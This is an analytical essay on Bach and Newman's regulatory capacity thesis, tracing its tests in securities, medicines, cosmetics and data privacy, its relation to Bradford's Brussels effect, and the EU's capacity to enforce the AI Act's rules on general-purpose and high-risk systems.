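# Bach and Newman's regulatory capacity thesis and the global reach of EU AI rules

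## The 2007 argument and its test in securities regulation

The regulatory capacity thesis is a political science explanation of why some governments spread their market rules beyond their borders. David Bach and Abraham Newman published it in the *Journal of European Public Policy*. Bach and Newman (2007) wrote that Europe was increasingly shaping public policy around the world, and that research stressing the size of its market could not satisfactorily explain this. They pointed instead to the growth of regulatory institutions inside Europe. They argued that a large market gives a government influence abroad only if its regulators can write rules, check compliance and punish breaches at home. The legal scholar Anu Bradford later built the idea into her account of the "Brussels effect". The thesis also bears on how far the EU's 2024 AI Act can reach outside the EU.

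A regulator is a public body that supervises a market. It turns general laws into detailed rules, inspects firms or demands reports from them, and penalises those that break the rules, for example by fining them or revoking their licences. In the EU, several bodies share this work. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. The European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of ministers from the member states, amend and adopt them. National authorities do most of the day-to-day enforcement, though in some fields, such as competition law, the Commission also enforces the rules.

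How uniform EU rules are across member states depends largely on their legal form. A regulation applies directly in every state, while a directive sets a result and leaves each state to write its own law to reach it, so one directive can produce many different systems. Bach and Newman (2008) recount in *Governing Lipitor and Listerine* how a 1965 directive on medicines required formal drug regulation but left the details to the member states. The states built separate national regimes, and some thirty years of efforts to harmonise them followed.

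### The market size argument

A simpler rival view is that governments that regulate large markets set the rules everyone else follows. The political scientist Daniel Drezner argued this in the online journal Cato Unbound (2007), when those governments were the United States and the EU. Exporters want access to big markets, and the bigger the market, the more they will change to get in. In *Globalization, harmonization, and competition*, Drezner (2005) used a simple game-theoretic model to argue that the great powers matter most in determining how far national policies converge. Common rules are possible if the two agree, but Drezner expected rival camps if they disagree.

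Other scholars looked at a country's share of one industry rather than at its whole economy. John Richards's study of civil aviation shows how size could affect a negotiation. Every negotiation has a reversion point, the rules that apply if the talks fail. A country with enough market power can set that point by itself, and its partners then accept terms they would otherwise refuse. After the Second World War, aircraft had to land and refuel often, so the territory of the British Empire gave British negotiators an advantage. Technical change later made those landing places less valuable, and the United States could then use its much larger share of the market.

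David Vogel partly corrected this picture by adding domestic politics. Firms that face strict rules at home want their foreign competitors to face them too, so they join environmental or consumer groups in lobbying for import restrictions. Foreign producers who need the market then drop their opposition to strict rules in their own countries, or even ask for them. Bach and Newman consider this an advance, but market size still ultimately decides who has influence in Vogel's account.

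### How capacity turns size into pressure

Bach and Newman (2005), in *Even Giants Need a Club*, the working paper that preceded their article, use the term regulatory capacity for how well a jurisdiction can formulate, monitor and enforce the rules of its own market. When a regulator demands that a foreign government change its rules, that government compares the harm that changing them would do to its economy with the harm that refusing would bring. Refusing brings harm only if the regulator can condemn the country's firms in public, fine them, or shut them out of the market. The size of the market limits how large that harm can be, but how likely it seems depends on whether the foreign government believes the regulator would discover a failure to adjust and could punish it. Its beliefs matter because it has to choose before it knows what the regulator will do.

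Bach and Newman make the argument in words. In symbols, which are not theirs, the foreign government adjusts when

p × L > c

where L is the loss that the penalty would cause, p is the perceived chance that the regulator imposes it, and c is the cost of adjusting.

For example, a country might lose 100 (in any currency) if market A shut it out and 40 if market B did, while adjusting to either market's rules would cost it 15. A's regulator is understaffed and has weak legal powers, so the probability p that it would shut the country out for not adjusting is 0.1, and the expected loss is 10. B's regulator is competent and can act, so p is 0.6 and the expected loss is 24. The country therefore adopts B's rules and ignores A's, although A is worth two and a half times as much to it. Capacity cannot fully replace size, though. A market worth only 10 to this country could not make it adjust, even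 with a perfect regulator, because the expected loss could not exceed 10.

The formula does not explain how penalties, which usually fall on firms, lead governments to change their laws. Lobbying of the kind Vogel describes is the obvious candidate. Bach and Newman also limit their claim to cases where a government wants to promote its rules, and they exclude convergence that comes from market coordination alone. A company that adopts a foreign standard everywhere because one product line is cheaper than two may therefore fall partly outside the theory.

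Bach and Newman divide regulatory capacity into three components. Regulatory expertise is the staff, budget and experience that a regulator needs to find problems, write rules and check compliance. Regulatory coherence means that one body has clear authority over a subject, so that agencies do not compete to define policy. Sanctioning authority is the legal power to punish, and its strongest form is exclusion from the market.

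Coherence is the most disputable of these, because a familiar argument in bargaining theory holds that division at home helps a negotiator, who can point to a parliament that will reject any deal that concedes more. In their 2008 paper, Bach and Newman reply that this works only where someone at home must ratify the result. Regulators who deal directly with each other, or who apply their own law to foreign firms, rarely face such a vote. They need a coherent opening move and an expert to negotiate for them.

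Bach and Newman multiply the three components instead of adding them, so strength in two cannot make up for the near-absence of the third. With invented scores between 0 and 1, a regulator that scores 0.6 on each component has a capacity of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. One that scores 0.9 for expertise, 0.9 for coherence and 0.1 for sanctioning authority has a capacity of only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081, even though its scores add up to more (1.9 against 1.8). A zero on any component reduces capacity to zero. This is intuitively plausible, since even excellent staff deter nobody if the law gives them no penalty to impose. However, Bach and Newman do not estimate the relationship from data, and there is no agreed scale for scoring regulators.

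They then set their main hypothesis and two corollaries against those they derive from the market size argument.

| | Market size argument | Regulatory capacity argument |
|---|---|---|
| Source of influence | The size of the domestic market | Capacity in the industry concerned, which activates the power latent in market size |
| Two large markets want opposite rules | Stalemate | The market with more capacity may prevail, even if the two are about equal in size |
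| Influence shifts suddenly | An outside shock, such as new technology or a fusion of markets | Earlier reform of domestic institutions, whose effect abroad comes with a lag |

The bottom row is the sharpest test because it concerns timing. If Europe's influence grows some years after it reforms its regulators, while its relative market size stays the same, that is evidence against the market size argument.

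### Securities regulation

Securities are tradable financial claims such as shares and bonds. Insider trading means trading them using important information that the public lacks, in breach of a duty of trust. In 1980, 11 of the 67 countries with stock exchanges (16 percent) banned it. By 1998, 83 of 97 did (about 85 percent). The United States had outlawed most forms in 1934, according to The Economist's *The cost of inequity* (2000), and Bach and Newman attribute the later spread largely to American influence.

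The exporter was the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the independent agency that has policed American securities markets since the 1930s. In the early 1980s Swiss bank secrecy obstructed the two largest insider trading cases it had ever brought. The SEC's regulators feared that business would move beyond their reach and that they would have to lower American standards to keep it. So they publicly suggested excluding from US markets anyone who would not waive foreign legal privileges such as bank secrecy. Alongside this threat, they offered foreign authorities bilateral agreements to share information and help with enforcement. By 2001 the world's securities regulators had more than 250 such agreements in force. The SEC had signed about fifty, more than any other regulator. Meanwhile, Britain, Japan, Germany and South Korea set up regulatory agencies modeled at least partly on the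 SEC.

Bach and Newman argue against the idea that stock markets simply adopted the rules they needed as they matured. Germany did not ban insider trading until 1994, because a ban conflicted with a system in which German companies owned large stakes in one another. London relied on private self-regulation until 1988 and was still the world's second exchange.

Market size explains the timing poorly, because American influence grew while the American lead in market size shrank. Bach and Newman compare the total value of US-listed shares with the combined total for Britain, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands. Between 1983 and 1991, as the SEC began its export campaign, the ratio fell from almost five to less than two. In the early 1990s, when Europe was closest in size, American regulators rebuffed a European attempt to make them adopt capital requirements for securities firms. They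 also vetoed European plans for each side to recognise the other's financial disclosure standards.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because even when the ratio was at its lowest, the American market was still much larger than the five European ones combined. A defender of the market size argument can say that the larger market won, as predicted, and that influence need not follow each movement in the ratio.

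Europe's later gains are harder to explain that way, because the ratio was roughly stable from the late 1990s, at around two and a half. In 2002 the EU required a single regulator to oversee all the operations of a financial conglomerate, and accepted foreign regulators in that role only if they met European standards. American regulators did not, and under pressure from US financial firms with business abroad, they substantially revised their rules. European officials also won exemptions for European companies and auditors from parts of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American corporate governance law of 2002. After long resistance, the SEC began working to bring American and international accounting standards closer together.

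Europe's institutions had changed. In the 1980s several European countries had no independent securities regulator, and stock exchange staff or junior finance ministry officials represented some of them in international meetings. An EU directive then required every member state to create an independent regulator, a process that Germany's reforms completed in 1994. The new agencies signed a cooperation agreement in 1997 and formed a joint forum. After a committee under Alexandre Lamfalussy recommended sweeping changes, the EU gave that forum a formal place in its policymaking as the Committee of European Securities Regulators. Much of the design came from the SEC, which had helped strengthen a rival by promoting independent agencies and cooperation agreements abroad.

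The sequence fits the corollary about timing, since reform began in the mid-1990s and influence followed from about 2002, but it does not rule out other causes. The collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001 had damaged confidence in American accounting just before the SEC softened its position on accounting standards. Comparing market size with regulatory capacity as explanations leaves out this possible cause.

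The two episodes also differ in the kind of influence involved. Alasdair Young, in *The European Union as a Global Regulator*, treats influence as a matter of degree, highest when other states adopt one's own rules. The SEC achieved something close to that. Europe stopped losing but did not match the SEC's influence. It mostly won exemptions, recognition and adjustments, a lesser form of influence that Young also finds in Bach and Newman's 2007 article.

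The insider trading figures need similar care, because an unenforced ban may change little. Bhattacharya and Daouk (2002), in *The World Price of Insider Trading*, found bans in 87 of 103 countries with stock markets but prosecutions in only 38. The cost of raising money by selling shares fell after the first prosecution, but the ban alone made no difference. Many governments had thus adopted the American rule without gaining its measured benefit. This is roughly what we would expect if they were responding to outside pressure, though a ban is also an easy way to advertise to foreign investors.

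*The international and domestic determinants of insider trading laws* (2010) offers a rival explanation, competition for investors, which does not require a threat from the SEC. In its statistical analyses of the worldwide spread of these laws, governments were more likely to adopt and enforce them when they had to compete for capital and when electoral rules let voters hold them accountable for the economy.

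In *Transgovernmental Networks and Domestic Policy Convergence*, Bach and Newman (2010) returned to the question using data on 116 countries from 1977 to 2006. Direct ties to powerful regulators made a country more likely to adopt insider trading rules. Membership of the International Organization of Securities Commissions, a forum where regulators exchange good practice, made it more likely to enforce them afterwards. The adoption result supports the claim that strong regulators matter, on a far larger sample than the original case. The enforcement result suggests that regulators learn from one another, which the calculation of penalties does not explain.

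### Medicines and cosmetics

Bach and Newman's 2008 paper, which they later published as *Governing Lipitor and Lipstick*, applied the argument to two related industries, medicines and cosmetics. The comparison is clever because the same American agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), oversees both. The FDA must approve any new medicine before its maker can sell it in the United States. It has no such power over cosmetics, except for colourants, and relies on an ingredient review that the industry runs. If capacity matters, the United States should lead in medicines and trail in cosmetics.

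Until the 1990s the FDA was the world's reference point for drug approval, partly because it had refused to approve thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that harmed more than 8,000 infants worldwide. Europe then gained equal influence over standards. Market size does not explain this change, because the EU's share of world medicine sales fell from 37.8 percent in 1990 to 27.8 percent in 2003, while the American share rose from 31.1 to 49.1 percent. Bach and Newman credit European reforms that ran from 1965 to the creation of a central medicines agency under a 1993 law.

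The dates fit the argument less well here. The FDA joined European and Japanese authorities in a standing conference on common testing standards in 1991, and it copied the European practice of charging companies for drug reviews in 1992. Both came before the central agency existed. American drug makers had complained for years about slow approvals, and average development times had grown from 8.1 years in the 1960s to 14.2 years by the 1980s. This domestic pressure, which Bach and Newman describe themselves, may explain the FDA's shift just as well as European capacity does.

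The EU has kept lists of permitted, restricted and banned cosmetic ingredients since 1976. The ten members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) essentially copied the European law in 2003. Japan moved towards the European model in 2001, and China banned many of the substances on the European list in 2007. Many American manufacturers found it cheaper to follow EU standards everywhere than to make different products for different markets. Market size is harder to rule out as an explanation in this industry, because Western Europe was the largest regional market, with 29 percent of world sales in 2006 against 21 percent for North America.

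The ASEAN case also shows that regulatory capacity can have influence without a threat. The EU sent technical experts to help draft the law, and the Commission paid for training in Europe. In the formula, this expertise lowers c, the cost of adjusting, but does not change p. Bach and Newman's account of the mechanism emphasizes punishment, but their evidence suggests that a capable regulator can also make its rules easier to copy.

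### Limits of the research design

In the 2005 paper, Bach and Newman concede that case studies can show that market size is not sufficient but cannot end the debate about domestic institutions. They call for a numerical index of regulatory capacity but do not supply one. They also acknowledge their transatlantic focus, suggest work on Japan and China, and say that China's state-building should soon make it an exporter of market rules. The 2008 paper describes the argument as probabilistic, meaning that capacity makes influence more likely but does not guarantee it.

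Bach and Newman say less about how they score capacity, which seems the more serious weakness. They judge each regulator strong or weak themselves, already knowing who prevailed. The working paper names budgets, staffing and years in existence as signs of expertise, yet its securities case gives no budget or headcount for the SEC or any European regulator. Its evidence for the SEC's strength includes praise from a senator. This risks circularity, because a regulator's success abroad may influence how they judge its capacity at home. Scoring capacity in advance, from staff numbers and legal powers, would reduce that risk.

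The 2005 paper also has only two cases, securities and personal data, each of which Bach and Newman follow over several decades. That is a small number for a theory with three components in addition to market size, because several explanations can fit the same history.

Young makes the broader complaint that research on the EU's global influence exaggerates it by focusing on successes. Bach and Newman do this less than most, since they include Europe's defeats in securities before the reforms and America's in cosmetics. But in all their cases regulators could close a valuable market to outsiders, and Young argues that capacity gives the EU the most leverage when it can do this. Where the EU cannot exclude anyone, capacity helps mainly by supplying information and a good example. The EU had no discernible success in getting worldwide action on aircraft emissions until it brought flights from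 outside the EU into its own emissions trading system. The UN's civil aviation body put the issue seriously on its agenda only after this step made exclusion a real prospect.

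## Data privacy and the step to the Brussels effect

Personal data is the other case in Bach and Newman's 2005 paper, and here too European regulators could shut out foreign companies. Companies that sell to Europeans, employ them or fly them across the Atlantic keep records about them, often on computers in other countries. A regulator that can stop those records from leaving Europe can disrupt much foreign business.

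### The 1995 directive

Sweden passed the first comprehensive privacy law, and Germany, France and other European countries followed in the 1970s. Their laws covered companies as well as governments, and independent agencies enforced them. The United States restricted only the government's use of data and left companies to regulate themselves.

A 1995 EU directive required every member state to have a comprehensive privacy law and let national authorities block transfers of personal data to countries without adequate privacy laws. It also gave those authorities a joint body, the Article 29 Group, with a permanent secretariat in the Commission. The Group found the laws of Switzerland, Canada and Hungary adequate and rejected Australia's as too lenient.

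Bach and Newman count nearly thirty countries on five continents that had followed the European model by 2004, despite a vocal American campaign against it. The count is generous. It seems to include five member states that the directive obliged to act, and some of the other countries, such as Hungary, had to adopt EU laws anyway because they were preparing to join. It also includes Australia, whose law the Article 29 Group had rejected. But Canada and Japan had moved away from the American approach without any such obligation.

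The United States had a much larger digital market than Europe. In 1999 it had about 31,000 secure web servers, the kind that handle credit card numbers, compared with roughly 9,000 in Europe. By 2002 the figures were 90,000 and 28,000. Bach and Newman conclude that market size cannot explain Europe's success, and point instead to the weakness of American regulators. Four federal bodies claimed some authority over privacy but hardly coordinated with each other, and the industry's own watchdogs could do little more than grant or withdraw a privacy seal. Where the United States did have regulatory capacity, such as in trademarks and internet domain names, it got its way.

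But server counts are a poor measure of what was at stake. The directive covered payroll files and bank records as well as online shopping, so a ban on transfers threatened business with the whole European economy, which was comparable in size to the American one. The two powers' demands were also unequal, since Bach and Newman report no American threat to punish a country for passing a strict privacy law. Canada could therefore lose something by ignoring Brussels but very little by ignoring Washington, an explanation that a defender of the market size argument could accept.

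### Safe Harbor and passenger records

American law could not pass the adequacy test, but cutting off data to the United States would have hurt European companies too. The EU and the United States settled on the Safe Harbor agreement. American companies could pledge to follow European rules for data from Europe, even when processing it in the United States, and accept enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission or by European authorities. Nearly 600 had signed up by 2004, including IBM, Marriott and Microsoft.

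Bach and Newman concede that the size of the American market may explain why the United States got this deal when a country like Chile probably would not have. In their view, the United States had a large market but lacked regulatory capacity, so it could resist change at home but could not offer the world an alternative. The legal scholar Paul Schwartz (2013) instead describes international privacy policymaking as a collaboration marked by accommodation and compromise, which the EU did not lead alone. Safe Harbor fits that description well, since American companies changed their practices while Congress did not change the law.

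The EU had to give way in a dispute over airline passenger data. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States demanded that airlines give its customs service detailed records on everyone flying into the country. The directive restricted such transfers. But new American laws let customs officials block flights, and they threatened to deny airlines landing rights and fine them $6,000 per passenger. The Department of Homeland Security had also appointed a chief privacy officer in 2003, so the Americans had their own expert in the negotiations.

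In 2004 the EU agreed to hand over some of the passenger data. It won limits on the original demand, which had covered even meal preferences, a possible clue to a passenger's religion. Neither market had changed much in size, and Bach and Newman attribute the result to America's great capacity in border control and aviation. This is their best evidence from the privacy case, because the same two powers reached a different result in a field where their relative capacity differed. A rival explanation is that after 2001 the American government probably wanted passenger data far more than it had ever wanted to defend lax privacy rules. Bach and Newman deliberately leave such motives out of their theory.

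### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford made political will part of her account. Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argued that the EU could spread its rules without treaties or other governments' cooperation. She built on Vogel's "California effect", in which manufacturers that must meet California's strict standards find it cheaper to meet them in every American state. Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, a shorter version of the article, gives five necessary conditions for the EU to spread its rules this way.

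| Condition | What it requires | Where Bradford thinks it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Market size | Access to the market is worth more to foreign firms than the cost of adjusting | American carmakers sold almost no cars in the EU, so its rules on scrapped vehicles barely affected them |
| Regulatory capacity | Institutions can produce rules and enforce them | Fast-growing Asian economies need time to build experienced regulators |
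| Strict standards | The government wants tighter rules than others have | Member states disagree about harmonising corporate tax |
| Inelastic targets | The regulated activity cannot move elsewhere, as consumers rarely do | Traders could avoid a financial transaction tax by moving their business abroad |
| Non-divisibility | Firms cannot run separate versions for separate markets, or do not find it worthwhile | Employers can easily apply different working hours in different countries |

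Without non-divisibility, the EU can make foreign firms obey its rules in Europe, but the rules do not spread beyond it. Bradford distinguishes legal, technical and economic reasons why a firm might not divide its business. A legal example is General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell. When the Commission prohibited it in 2001, the deal collapsed everywhere, although American authorities had cleared it, because two companies cannot merge in one market and stay separate in another. Bradford's technical example is Google's difficulty in isolating its European data. An economic example is Dow Chemical, which made its entire production comply with the EU's chemicals law.

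Bradford uses the term "de facto Brussels effect" for companies applying EU rules outside the EU when no law requires them to. The de jure effect occurs when foreign governments adopt EU-style laws. In her original account, the de facto effect leads to the de jure one, because exporters that already meet the EU's standard then lobby their own governments to impose it on local competitors.

In *The European Union in a globalised world*, an interview about her 2020 book, Bradford (2021) says that governments also copy EU laws because they are detailed, exist in many languages and come with technical assistance, so a country with few experts can in effect outsource the drafting. That is close to what happened when Southeast Asian countries adopted the EU's cosmetics law. Almada (2025) points out in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* that people now use the term "Brussels effect" for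 any influence the EU has on lawmaking elsewhere. This makes the theory harder to test, since a foreign law that resembles an EU one then counts as evidence for it even if no company lobbied for that law.

### What Bradford took from Bach and Newman

Bradford cites Bach and Newman's 2007 article for the narrow point that only jurisdictions able to exclude non-complying firms from their markets can force others to adjust. Her definition of capacity resembles theirs, and she too mentions expertise and sanctions. She does not make coherence a separate component, although she notes that the EU's capacity is greatest in fields such as competition policy and most limited in foreign policy, where member states retain much authority.

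She also complains that writers on regulatory capacity often wrongly assume that governments with this capacity will want to use it. She names nobody, and the charge would be unfair to Bach and Newman, who say they are explaining what governments can do when they choose to promote their rules.

Bach and Newman's deeper difference with Bradford is over how rules spread. They explain deliberate pressure and set aside convergence through markets alone. Bradford puts markets at the centre and distinguishes her mechanism from threats and sanctions. In her account, the EU regulates its own market, companies adapt, and some of them find a single standard cheaper. In the 2021 interview, she says the effect was long a largely unintended by-product of building the single market, though the Commission later found it useful.

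Bach and Newman's account and Bradford's each rely partly on the other's mechanism. Bach and Newman call European privacy rules the de facto international standard partly because multinationals were unlikely to pay for two data processing systems. This is an argument from non-divisibility, made seven years before Bradford's article, and by Bach and Newman's own definition it is not evidence of deliberate influence. Bradford's argument still requires a credible penalty, because a company that expects no fine or exclusion from the market has little reason to adapt even in Europe.

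The two accounts fit together if we treat the company's choice as two decisions. It complies in Europe if the expected penalty exceeds the cost of adjusting (p × L > c, as for a foreign government). It then applies the rule worldwide if

s > g

where s is the cost of running a separate European version and g is the extra profit it could make under laxer rules elsewhere. (The notation is not Bradford's.) If a separate version costs 5 million euros a year and laxer rules would earn the company 3 million, it will use one standard everywhere. If they would earn it 50 million, it will split its service. Regulatory capacity affects the first decision but has little to do with the second.

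The theories also differ on what happens when regulators in two large markets want different rules. Drezner expects rival camps, Bach and Newman expect the more capable regulator to prevail, and Bradford expects the stricter one to. The privacy case cannot show which prediction is right, because the EU was both stricter and more capable. The passenger records dispute does not fit Bradford's prediction easily, because a company can adopt the strictest standard everywhere only if it is legal everywhere, and an airline that withheld data to satisfy European law would have broken American law.

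### The General Data Protection Regulation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in May 2018. It applies directly in every member state and allows fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. On paper, this greatly increased both coherence and sanctioning authority, so Bach and Newman's theory would predict more influence some years later.

Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, says that the GDPR inspired California's privacy act of 2018 and Brazil's data protection law of 2020, and that Apple and Google adopted its standards for their global markets. But the timing of California's act doesn't fit well with an explanation based on enforcement, because the state passed it the month after the GDPR took effect, before European authorities had any record of enforcing the regulation. For California, imitation seems a more likely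 explanation than fear of a penalty.

Governments have also copied the power to block data transfers. Chander and Schwartz (2023), in *Privacy and/or Trade*, found that more than sixty countries outside the EU now assess whether other countries' privacy laws are adequate for data to be sent there. This is strong evidence of de jure influence, but not of a single global standard, because each country makes its own assessment. Chander and Schwartz think this favours the largest companies, which can best cope with so many regimes.

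Bach and Newman suggested in 2005 that comprehensive American privacy regulation might be only a matter of time. Twenty years later, Congress had still not passed a federal privacy law, as Zach Meyers of the Centre for European Reform observed in *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* (Competition Policy International, 2025).

Enforcement has led to some actual exclusion. Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company suspended its services there. A single national authority took that step under the GDPR, which had not given enforcement to one central body. European courts have also twice struck down arrangements for sending data to the United States, beginning with Safe Harbor. Bach and Newman do not include courts among their components of capacity, but these courts made the threat of exclusion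 real by striking down deals that the Commission had negotiated.

Such strictness can backfire. Meyers warns that other countries may give up if the EU's conditions for data transfers become unattainable, and he doubts that the United States will weaken its surveillance powers to satisfy European courts. Young argues more generally that strict rules give the EU leverage only until the cost of adjusting exceeds the value of market access.

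Companies do not always extend their European changes to the rest of the world. Meta responded to the GDPR by introducing paid versions of Facebook and Instagram without targeted advertising, but as of January 2025 it had not offered them outside Europe. After EU competition cases, Microsoft sold versions of Windows without its own media player or browser, and Google changed how it listed comparison shopping sites, but both did so only in Europe. By contrast, Apple is dropping its own iPhone connector worldwide because of the EU's common charger rules.

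The comparison of s and g roughly predicts these choices. An online service can show different versions to users in different places fairly cheaply, and targeted advertising is very profitable, whereas a second iPhone design needs its own production and supply chain. Bradford foresaw part of this in 2014, when she wrote that new technology might overcome the difficulty of separating internet services, and that companies would have a reason to develop it.

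Reputation matters too. In the 2021 interview she argued that some firms avoid giving Europeans better treatment because other customers would resent it. Meyers adds that this pressure reverses when an EU rule annoys users or makes a service worse. Divisibility therefore varies between provisions of the same law, and Meyers says only that several of the largest technology companies follow "at least parts of" the GDPR everywhere.

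### Europe as a customer

Meyers disputes the common objection that the EU's influence must fade as its share of the world economy shrinks, arguing that a foreign company cares about how much it can sell in Europe, not how much Europe produces. Europe takes about 30 percent of the world's services imports. It was already the largest importer in 2012, and its lead has grown since. Meta earns 22 percent of its revenue in Europe and Apple 24 percent.

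Meyers also argues that digital companies are easier to pressure than exporters of goods. A manufacturer shut out of Europe can sell its products elsewhere. An online service is usually available in other countries already and can add users at almost no cost, so if it leaves Europe, it loses that revenue without freeing up anything to sell elsewhere.

This is a good reply to the objection about output, although its figures make it look more precise than it is. Services imports include shipping and tourism as well as software, and Apple's "Europe" segment also covers India, the Middle East and Africa. The argument covers only L, the possible loss, and not whether European regulators will enforce their rules. It does suggest that comparing sales is a better test of the market size argument than counting servers. Bradford likewise measures market power by comparing a company's sales in the regulated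 market with its sales at home and elsewhere.

### The international setting

Abraham Newman and Elliot Posner later revised the capacity argument in *Putting the EU in Its Place*. They treat capacity as relative, so European regulators gain an advantage when their American counterparts are weak and lose it if those counterparts improve. They add a second factor, the density of international institutions, meaning how far existing organisations and agreed rules already cover a subject. They expect the EU to export its rules or set the agenda early where the gap in capacity is large, and to negotiate where the powers are evenly matched and institutions are dense.

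This predicts only the EU's strategy, but the setting can also affect whether the EU succeeds. In the dispute over genetically modified crops, the EU could not always assert its interests despite its large market and well-developed regulation. That dispute went through the World Trade Organization, which has formal powers to make and enforce rules.

Young finds a similar pattern. He lists data protection among the few services in which EU rules explicitly reach suppliers based abroad, which makes privacy an unusually favourable case for both theories. Elsewhere the EU has achieved less. In trade agreements it persuaded some partners to adopt international standards, with most success in Central America, where its relative power was greatest. In the talks on a global Maritime Labour Convention on seafarers' working conditions, it had effectively no influence until its member states began to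 present common positions in 2003, after negotiators had settled many of the important issues.

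## The EU's capacity to enforce the AI Act

The EU moved early to regulate AI. Its AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the European Commission, in its overview *AI Act*, calls it the "first-ever legal framework on AI". Regulators' capacity to enforce the Act differs a good deal between its rules for general-purpose models and its rules for high-risk systems.

### What the Act requires, and when

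The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans some practices outright, such as manipulating people or scoring them unfairly in ways that threaten their rights. High-risk systems are legal, but their providers must manage risks, check their data, keep records and make human oversight possible. Some of these systems stand alone, and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among their uses. Others are safety components of products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices. A lighter tier requires only disclosure, such as telling users that a chatbot is not human or labelling a deepfake.

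General-purpose AI models have separate rules, because one model can end up in many products. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of the most advanced models must also address "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. The Act applies to anyone who places AI on the EU market, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* notes, so it binds American and Chinese developers too.

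*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* of 8 July 2026 moved the start of the AI Act's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027. The regulation began as the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices |
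| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties; transparency rules |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems in regulated products |

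The Commission had wanted to tie the dates for the high-risk rules to the readiness of standards and other support. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the final text sets fixed dates instead, which makes it easier for companies to plan. But the delay will have effects beyond 2028, because high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. Companies can therefore launch systems during the extra months and keep selling them under this exemption. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

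### Expertise

Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before the new powers began. The Office as a whole is larger, but this unit must judge whether the most advanced models are safe enough, and the companies it supervises are far bigger and know their own models better. The figure does at least provide a measure of expertise before anyone knows how far the Act will spread. Bach and Newman's cases lacked such an early measure.

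Outside experts add some capacity. The Scientific Panel, an advisory body of 60 independent specialists, first met in the summer of 2026, and the AI Office appointed the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate to advise it on testing. The 2026 regulation also requires the AI Office to have adequate resources, including enough permanent technical staff, but it sets no amount and leaves funding to the EU's ordinary budget negotiations.

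Campaign organisations, members of the European Parliament and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wrote an open letter to EU leaders about enforcement. According to the summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they argue that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs the means to check those claims, for example on computing power and test results. The signatories want stricter enforcement, so they have reason to stress the gap, but a regulator that cannot repeat a developer's tests has to take the results largely on trust.

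The technical standards for high-risk systems are also late. These standards translate the Act's general requirements into specifications, and the law presumes that a company that follows them complies. Without them, it is hard to say what compliance means. In *MARLA*, a paper with a co-author from the AI Office, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026) point out that there is no consensus on how accurate, robust or unbiased a system must be in a given setting. An engineer asked to assess robustness will pick a benchmark and a threshold, while a lawyer will think about obligations and the state of the art, and neither can easily check the other's work. Much will depend on expert judgment, which makes the shortage of experts more serious.

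### Coherence

Authority over general-purpose models is about as clear as it could be, because the Commission has exclusive competence and exercises it through the AI Office. The 2026 regulation extended this competence to many systems that developers build on their own models. If a company sells a recruitment tool based on its own model, the AI Office supervises both, but if another company builds the tool, a national authority supervises the tool and the AI Office supervises only the model. The AI Office also supervises AI within the largest online platforms and search engines.

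The exceptions, which national authorities still supervise, are AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts, and systems that police forces, border authorities and certain financial institutions provide. National authorities also supervise the high-risk systems of every company that does not make its own model, so they oversee most of the high-risk tier.

Each member state needs notifying authorities, which approve the bodies that certify products, and market surveillance authorities, which police systems on sale. It must also name a single contact point. Citing a European Parliament briefing, Gao Ya (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that only 8 of the 27 had told the Commission of their contact point by March 2026, though the deadline was 2 August 2025. A state may have chosen its authorities without completing this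 step, so the count is only a rough guide, and it may have risen since. But in August 2026 the Commission was still urging governments to designate authorities properly and give them enough resources.

Even with national authorities in place in all 27 member states, countries could interpret the same requirement differently. Buscemi and colleagues warn that applying identical duties in different ways can undo the harmonisation the law is meant to achieve. The AI Act is a regulation, so every state has the same text, but without settled standards it could still produce some of the variation associated with directives.

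### Sanctioning authority

The Commission has strong formal powers over general-purpose models. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) explains that it can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the market, and fine its provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros, the maximum fine would be 600 million. Exclusion from the market is a greater threat, because if that company earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU, it would lose 4 billion euros in a year, nearly seven times the maximum fine.

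For the AI systems it supervises, the AI Office can also inspect premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover. But its officials can enter only premises inside the EU, and most leading developers work elsewhere. Exclusion from the EU market is also less of a threat to a developer that lets anyone download its model, because copies stay in circulation whatever the Commission decides.

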